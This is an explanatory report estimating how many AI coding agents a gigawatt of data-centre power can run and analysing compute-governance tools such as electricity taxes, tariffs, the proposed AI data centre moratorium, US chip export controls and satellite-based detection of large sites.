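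Artificial Analysis has measured agents per chip, which gives a check on the 24 million figure. Its AgentPerf test replays recorded coding sessions with prefix caching and adds simulated agents until the system can no longer maintain a set speed. Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip is the result at 30 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis found that GB300 racks deliver up to 2.83 times the output of GB200 racks, so a GB200 chip should run between 20 and 57 agents. Half a million GB200 chips would then run 10 to 29 million agents.

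On the test's headline measure, Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300. That megawatt covers only the GPUs and their memory, which draw about 0.94 kilowatts per chip. The rest of the server and the network bring the total to about 2 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt for all the computing equipment would run about 29 million agents, rather than the 61 million obtained by scaling up Nvidia's figure.

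The count also depends on how fast each agent has to run. At 20 tokens a second, the GB300 result rises to 91,507 agents per megawatt, according to Forkast. That is 49% more agents, each working at two-thirds of the speed, so total output is almost the same.

Li and Bye's counts imply that a frontier-model agent uses 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the hardware that could run 24 million DeepSeek agents would run only 0.4 to 2 million frontier-model agents.

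Those figures allow a rough test of Amodei's prediction. Outside forecasters expect Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If all that capacity ran frontier-model agents on GB200s at ten times human thinking speed, it would support about 1 to 5 million of them. "Millions" therefore looks about right at the bottom of Amodei's speed range, but too high by about a factor of ten at 100 times human speed.

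### Twice the price or half the power

One gigawatt runs 24 million agents. If the chips are already running, doubling the price of electricity would not change that number, because the chips rent for many times the cost of their power. If a builder has a fixed budget, the doubling would raise the cost of ownership by 7%, so the builder would buy 7% fewer chips and run 7% fewer agents. Halving the power supply at the original price would cut the number of agents to about 12 million.

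| Case | Chips running | Agents at once | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt, normal price | 500,000 | 24 million | |
| Price doubled, chips already running | 500,000 | 24 million | none |
| Price doubled, fixed budget | 467,000 | 22 million | −7% |
| Half the power, normal price | 250,000 | 12 million | −50% |
| Half the power, 40% more chips per megawatt | 350,000 | 17 million | −30% |

The last row uses a figure from Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, which advertises power-management software that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. An owner short of power has a strong reason to use it, so the loss would probably fall between 30% and 50%.

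To cut the fixed-budget builder's count by half, the price of electricity would have to rise about fifteenfold, to $1.28 per kilowatt-hour.

A delay in getting power can reduce the number of agents running on a given date as much as a permanent shortage can. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a lack of power held up all new capacity by six months, the number of agents on any given day would be about 45% lower than planned.

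### Which inputs move the count most

The inputs below are in order of how much they could change the number of agents over about two years.

| Input | Plausible change | Effect on agents running |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task, including input length | The ranges in the gigawatt example | Up to 1,300-fold |
| Chip supply | Computing capacity grows 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year | 7 to 11 times as many in two years |
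| Efficiency | Agents per unit of computing grow 1.8-fold a year | About 3 times as many in two years |
| Power supply | Half the expected power | 30–50% fewer where power is the limit, otherwise no change |
| Power price | Doubles | At most 7% fewer |

Tokens per task come first because they can change enough to offset years of growth in chip supply. If the typical input grew from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, the example gigawatt would run one-twelfth as many agents, offsetting two years of that growth. Artificial Analysis already observes coding agents with inputs above 100,000 tokens. If agents kept shorter histories, the same gigawatt could run more of them.

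The efficiency figure comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, in which Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing grew 2.6-fold. Efficiency could move up the list with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. Nvidia advertises up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt, but SemiAnalysis has yet to review those results. The maximum applies to the most favourable speed setting, but a third of it across ordinary work would add as many agents as two years of growth in chip supply.

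Whether efficiency or power supply matters more also depends on the site. Where power is the limit, doubling efficiency makes up for losing half the power. OpenAI expects its computing capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, it would have enough power to run about six times as many agents as in 2025, even without efficiency gains.

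The price of electricity affects the forecast number of agents far less than any other input. Doubling it changes the number by about as much as assuming that each agent writes 37 tokens a second instead of 35.

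## Taxes, limits and controls on chips and power

Doubling the price of electricity would remove at most 7% of the agents on a site, while halving the site's power supply could remove 30% to 50%. The choice of tool therefore matters to a government that wants fewer agents or a say in who runs them. Compute governance means steering AI by regulating or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. Its tools range from taxes on power to bans on selling chips to certain countries.

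### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early full case for governing AI through chips, gives four reasons for starting there. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill industrial buildings and draw megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published model. Computing power comes in standard units that a regulator can count. Very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. A regulator could in principle track every new chip from the factory to the data center.

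It is harder to target AI through electricity than through chips. Utilities meter electricity precisely, but thousands of companies generate it, everyone needs it, and a kilowatt-hour that runs an agent is identical to one that runs a dishwasher. A rule on power can therefore single out AI only by targeting the buildings where it runs.

Controls on chips affect running agents as well as training new models, since serving a popular model takes thousands of chips. But a single running copy may need only a few dozen, according to the 2024 paper. So a country with too few chips to train a frontier model could still run a fair number of agents on a model that someone else trained and published.

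### Taxing power and equipment

A tax on electricity could reduce the number of agents because builders with fixed budgets would buy fewer chips and users facing higher prices would run fewer agents. A 100% tax would add $590 million a year, or 7%, to the cost of owning Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre, so the same budget would buy about 6.5% fewer chips. Electricity is 1% to 4% of a user's bill, so at a price elasticity of 0.5 to 1, the same tax would lead users to run between 0.5% and 4% fewer agents. Cutting chip purchases enough to halve the number of agents would take a tax of about 1,400%.

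Britain is a rough guide to the effect of a large tax on power. Industrial power there costs about as much as American power would under a 200% tax, and companies still build large data centres there. They do so partly to be near customers, so a tax might have more effect in a place with fewer advantages.

Governments can also make the equipment more expensive. The next table gives Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of how much each measure would reduce the value of a 100-megawatt American site, and how much it would add to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's gigawatt data center. The comparison assumes that 60% of a tariff is passed on to the buyer. For the yearly cost, the loss of state tax incentives is treated as a 6% sales tax on servers and network equipment.

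| Measure | Value lost, 100 megawatts | Added yearly cost, 1 gigawatt | Fewer agents on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million (4%) | $590 million (7%) | 6.5% |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million (3%) | $370 million (4%) | 4% |
| 20% tariff on servers | $172 million (2%) | $740 million (9%) | 8% |
| 5% tariff on servers | $43 million (0.4%) | $190 million (2%) | 2% |

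In the Carnegie model, a 20% tariff does less than half the harm of doubling the price of power, but in the calculation of the owner's yearly cost, the tariff adds more. This is partly because the Carnegie model applies the tariff only to servers assembled in Taiwan, while the yearly figure covers all servers and network equipment. The Carnegie model also values the business after twelve years at eight times its average yearly earnings before depreciation, which are reduced by higher power prices but not by higher server prices, since the price of servers is counted as depreciation. The paper's ranking of power prices above tariffs is therefore less secure than its finding about delay.

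American states mostly subsidise data centres rather than restrict them. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that Virginia gave data centres $732 million in subsidies in 2024 and that Texas was set to give over $1 billion in 2025. If one state withdrew its subsidies, a builder could move to another. If they all did, a site would lose about 3% of its value, which would stop few projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a lucrative industry.

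The main objection to using an electricity tax to slow AI is that it would do little during a boom, when the number of agents is growing fastest. It would have the most effect in a slump, because power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. But a tax that barely reduces electricity use during a boom would be a dependable source of revenue. Litowitz and colleagues project that America's AI electricity bill will be $23 billion in 2028, and a 100% tax would raise almost that much.

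In March 2026 technology companies pledged to supply their own power. The pledge could raise their costs as a tax on electricity would, by an amount that depends on how they carry it out. A company that pays for a large new power plant might pay close to the grid price for its electricity. Relying on its own solar panels and batteries, at the 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in Newkirk and colleagues' model, would add 16% to the cost of Epoch AI's data centre, slightly more than a 200% tax on electricity would.

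### Limiting connections and construction

A 100-megawatt site that earns nearly $200 million a month and pays $5 million for electricity would keep everything running if a tax doubled that bill to $10 million. A rule limiting the same site to 90 megawatts would idle a tenth of its chips, cutting the 2.4 million coding agents it could run by about 240,000.

A tax could in theory have the same effect as a limit on megawatts, but to set the rate, the government would have to know how much users were willing to pay, and that changes quickly. Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt nearly quadrupled in a year. A tax high enough to halve the number of agents last year might hardly reduce it now, while the limit would still restrict them.

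A cap has an effect only if it is lower than what the available chips and customer demand would support anyway. A cap on power would do little in China, where chips are scarcer than power. A tax raises money for the government, whereas a cap lets the owners of existing data centres charge more and keep the extra money, because nobody can build a competitor.

Waits for grid connections already limit data center construction, though nobody designed them to slow AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of Britain. Some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium because of the backlog in Germany, so a limit in one country can move construction to a neighboring one.

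The other way to get around a limit on connections is to generate power on site. Solar panels and batteries can run a site at 27 to 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, so for a builder who can use them, the limit acts like an electricity tax of roughly 220% to 300%. At current rents, many would pay it.

Some limits apply only when the grid is under strain. Tanner and colleagues describe a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software slowed or paused less urgent AI work and sent some requests to other regions, cutting the site's power use by 25% for three hours. A rule that required this a few times a year would help the grid but barely reduce the number of agents running.

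Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, giving workers a share of the gains, and preventing new data centres from raising household electricity bills. The freeze would cover any site that runs AI "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling. It would apply whatever the site's source of power, so developers could not avoid it by generating their own.

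*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Sanders, calls the bill a reasonable pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

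If it did pass, it would have a far larger effect than any likely tax. The next table assumes that American capacity would otherwise follow Li's estimates for the world, in which computing grows 2.6-fold a year and agents per unit of computing grow 1.8-fold. It also assumes that users want all the agents.

| Case | Computing after two years | Agents after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.8 times today's | 22 times today's |
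| Electricity price doubles, budgets fixed | 6.3 times | 20 times |
| Moratorium, but owners may swap old chips for new ones | Up to 2 times | Up to 6 times |
| Moratorium, no new chips | Unchanged | Up to 3 times |

The third row assumes that owners replace every chip and that computing per kilowatt-hour keeps improving by 40% a year. The bill may not allow those replacements, because it counts server racks as part of a data centre and bans upgrading. The last row is also an upper limit, because some efficiency gains come with new chips. Still, even the strictest freeze leaves room for growth, because better software lets the same machines run more agents.

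A company could also run many agents below the 20-megawatt threshold. A site just under it has about 14 megawatts for computing after cooling and losses, enough for 7,000 GB200 GPUs and roughly 340,000 coding agents. The bill counts connected sites under one owner as a single data centre, but a company could build several small, unconnected ones. Whether that would be legal depends on the meaning of "at scale", which the bill doesn't define.

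Builders could also go abroad. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay lowers the value of an American site by about 5%, enough to put it behind sites in the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A company that couldn't build in America could therefore build in any of those four countries and lose about 5% at most. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI chips and servers to any country without comparable laws, which probably no country has yet. Read literally, the clause would stop exports of Nvidia's AI data centre chips almost everywhere, and Huawei would be one of the few companies still free to sell.

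### Controlling who gets the chips

Where chips are the scarce input, as in China, export controls directly limit the number of agents. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has both loosened and tightened its rules for the next tier this year. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, moved licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the amount sold to American customers. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that Chinese-owned companies based in other countries also need a licence.

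Chinese companies could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese firms from sites in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The November 2026 rule is an attempt to stop companies from getting around the export controls by renting computing from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such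 customers have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one as well, unless the buyer's parent company is American.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published speeds, an H100 scores about 15,800 and a GB200 GPU about 40,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200 GPUs, counted across all of an operator's linked data centres. Three hundred GB200 GPUs could run about 14,000 coding agents on a large open model, so the rule covers quite small operations. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Enforcing that exemption will require checking that chips rented for recommendation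 systems aren't running agents.

Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were refusing to supply smaller cloud companies if any of the capacity would go to Chinese customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia had asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the Southeast Asian countries on the rule's list, and that banks had frozen related loans. Renting abroad and buying permitted chips were both getting harder even before the rule, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), which put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

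Smuggling has weakened the older controls. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If those were all GB200s, they could run about 36 million coding agents, though older chips would run fewer. The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The gap shows that servers reach China through other countries. It doesn't show how many contain AI chips, because the category also includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit suggest that many do.

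Nanos and colleagues say that under the November rule, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### How far cheap power can replace good chips

China's power is cheap and plentiful enough to make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. The speed at which chips read their memory often limits how quickly a model can generate text. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses about 1.9 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for the same memory speed, and more than twice as much for the same number of raw calculations. Matching one gigawatt of NVL72 systems at running agents would therefore take about 1.9 gigawatts of CloudMatrix systems. China could easily supply that much power. Tanner and colleagues report that it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year.

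Power for the Chinese site would not cost much more either. At Epoch AI's load, the site would use 13.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $810 million at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Power for the American site would cost about $640 million at 9 cents. At the halved rates some Chinese local governments offer, the Chinese bill would fall to about $400 million.

The difficulty is getting enough chips, whatever the price of electricity. One CloudMatrix has 384 chips, and the Chinese site would need about 3,200 CloudMatrix systems, or 1.2 million chips, to match 500,000 of Nvidia's.

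Cheap power keeps old chips in use for longer. In China, for example, second-hand V100s cost less to run than a new server. But it took about 390 of those V100s to match one new B200, so even millions of them would add only as much output as a few thousand modern chips.

The usual objection to export controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes this worry, China's retaliatory limits on exporting raw materials for chipmaking, and the reply that China was working towards independence long before the controls began. Both the objection and the reply can be true, and controls may reduce the number of Chinese agents for several years, then increase the number that run on Chinese chips.

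### What electricity use reveals

Power is more useful to regulators as a way to detect and measure large AI sites than as something to regulate. These sites need transmission lines, substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images to estimate a site's total power, then checks the estimate against permits and company statements. By late 2025 it had covered 13 American sites holding about 15% of the AI chips delivered worldwide.

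Several proposed international agreements would use the same signs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare satellite images and power use with what each country declares. Some of the evidence is already public, since ordinary satellite images show the power lines of aluminium smelters, which need about as much electricity as a large data centre.

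These methods work down to about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect larger sites but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could run about 170,000 coding agents, by the arithmetic used for the moratorium's threshold. The amount of computing that can go undetected also grows each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, if 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s today, it will power the equivalent of about 100,000 in five years.

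A cluster at the November rule's threshold, around 300 GB200 GPUs, needs less than a tenth of the power at which satellites can reliably spot one, so enforcement will have to depend on sales records, customer checks and informers. Such records can identify many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, though knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands and about 3.4 million belonged to small or unknown owners.

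A site's electricity meter also shows the same reading whether the site is training a model, answering users or running agents. The same gigawatt might run 250,000 agents or 330 million, depending on how fast each one works and how much it reads. A power reading therefore gives an upper limit on computing but hardly any information about the number of agents.

Owners can also keep a site's power use out of the utility's records by generating electricity on site, although gas turbines usually need permits and give off a lot of heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of secret generation on a larger scale, since reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. By comparison, 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts.

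A cheaper way to defeat the method is to spread the work across many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training models across many small clusters, which inspectors would struggle to find. Agents are even easier to spread out than training, which needs constant communication between chips. Agents work mostly independently, so a company could divide a million of them among dozens of buildings without slowing them much.

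Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing will become impossible before tracking new chips does, because there are few chip factories and small data centres are easy to disguise. They also see power as important to enforcement, because the operator of a monitored site could cut the electricity to every chip from one place if inspectors couldn't confirm what the site was doing. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether any country would agree to such measures.

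The simplest way to get evidence would be to require companies to report it. Tanner and colleagues find that technology companies face few requirements to disclose the energy their AI uses, although the European Union now collects data on the total energy use of large data centres. The moratorium bill would go further, requiring public quarterly reports on each AI site's energy use and inspections to check them.

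### Agents on private machines

Most of these measures do not apply to an agent running on someone's own computer. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it without going through a seller or cloud company. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme excludes consumer graphics cards. The moratorium would not apply to an ordinary office, or the November rule to a gaming PC in Chicago.

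A tax on all electricity would raise the cost of running agents by a larger share at home than in data centres, because power is about a third of the cost of a home graphics card that runs all day. It would therefore push some agents from homes into data centres, while a tax on data centres alone would push some the other way. Neither tax would move many of the strongest agents, since frontier models are too big to run well on household equipment. The agents that escape regulation by running at home are therefore mostly weaker ones, at least until smaller models catch up.

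### The case against restriction

ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that bans and caps target the wrong problem. Data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in the world's electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. ITIF argues that household bills depend more on market rules than on how much power data centres use. In some regions, utilities pay power stations to be available in future years based on forecast demand, so households can pay more before anyone builds a data centre. In regions that pay only for the electricity delivered, similar growth in demand doesn't cause the same jump in prices. ITIF would change those rules and reward data centres that use less power at peak times.

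This is a good argument against a ban meant to protect household bills, but its global figure doesn't show how strained some local grids are. Tanner and colleagues report that data centres account for 42% of electricity demand in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin. Better pricing might still be the right answer in those cities, but a regulator there would have good reason to ration new connections in the meantime.

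Other objections apply even if the goal is to slow AI itself. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges, and licensing its use could protect the largest companies from competition. A cap also costs the economy up to $2.4 billion a year in lost computing sales for every 100 megawatts it blocks.

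A supporter of the moratorium could accept ITIF's whole argument about electricity prices and still want the moratorium, because protecting household electricity bills is only one of the legislation's conditions for ending it. Even if Congress fixed the pricing rules, the moratorium would continue until Congress also passed laws on approving AI products and sharing the gains with workers.
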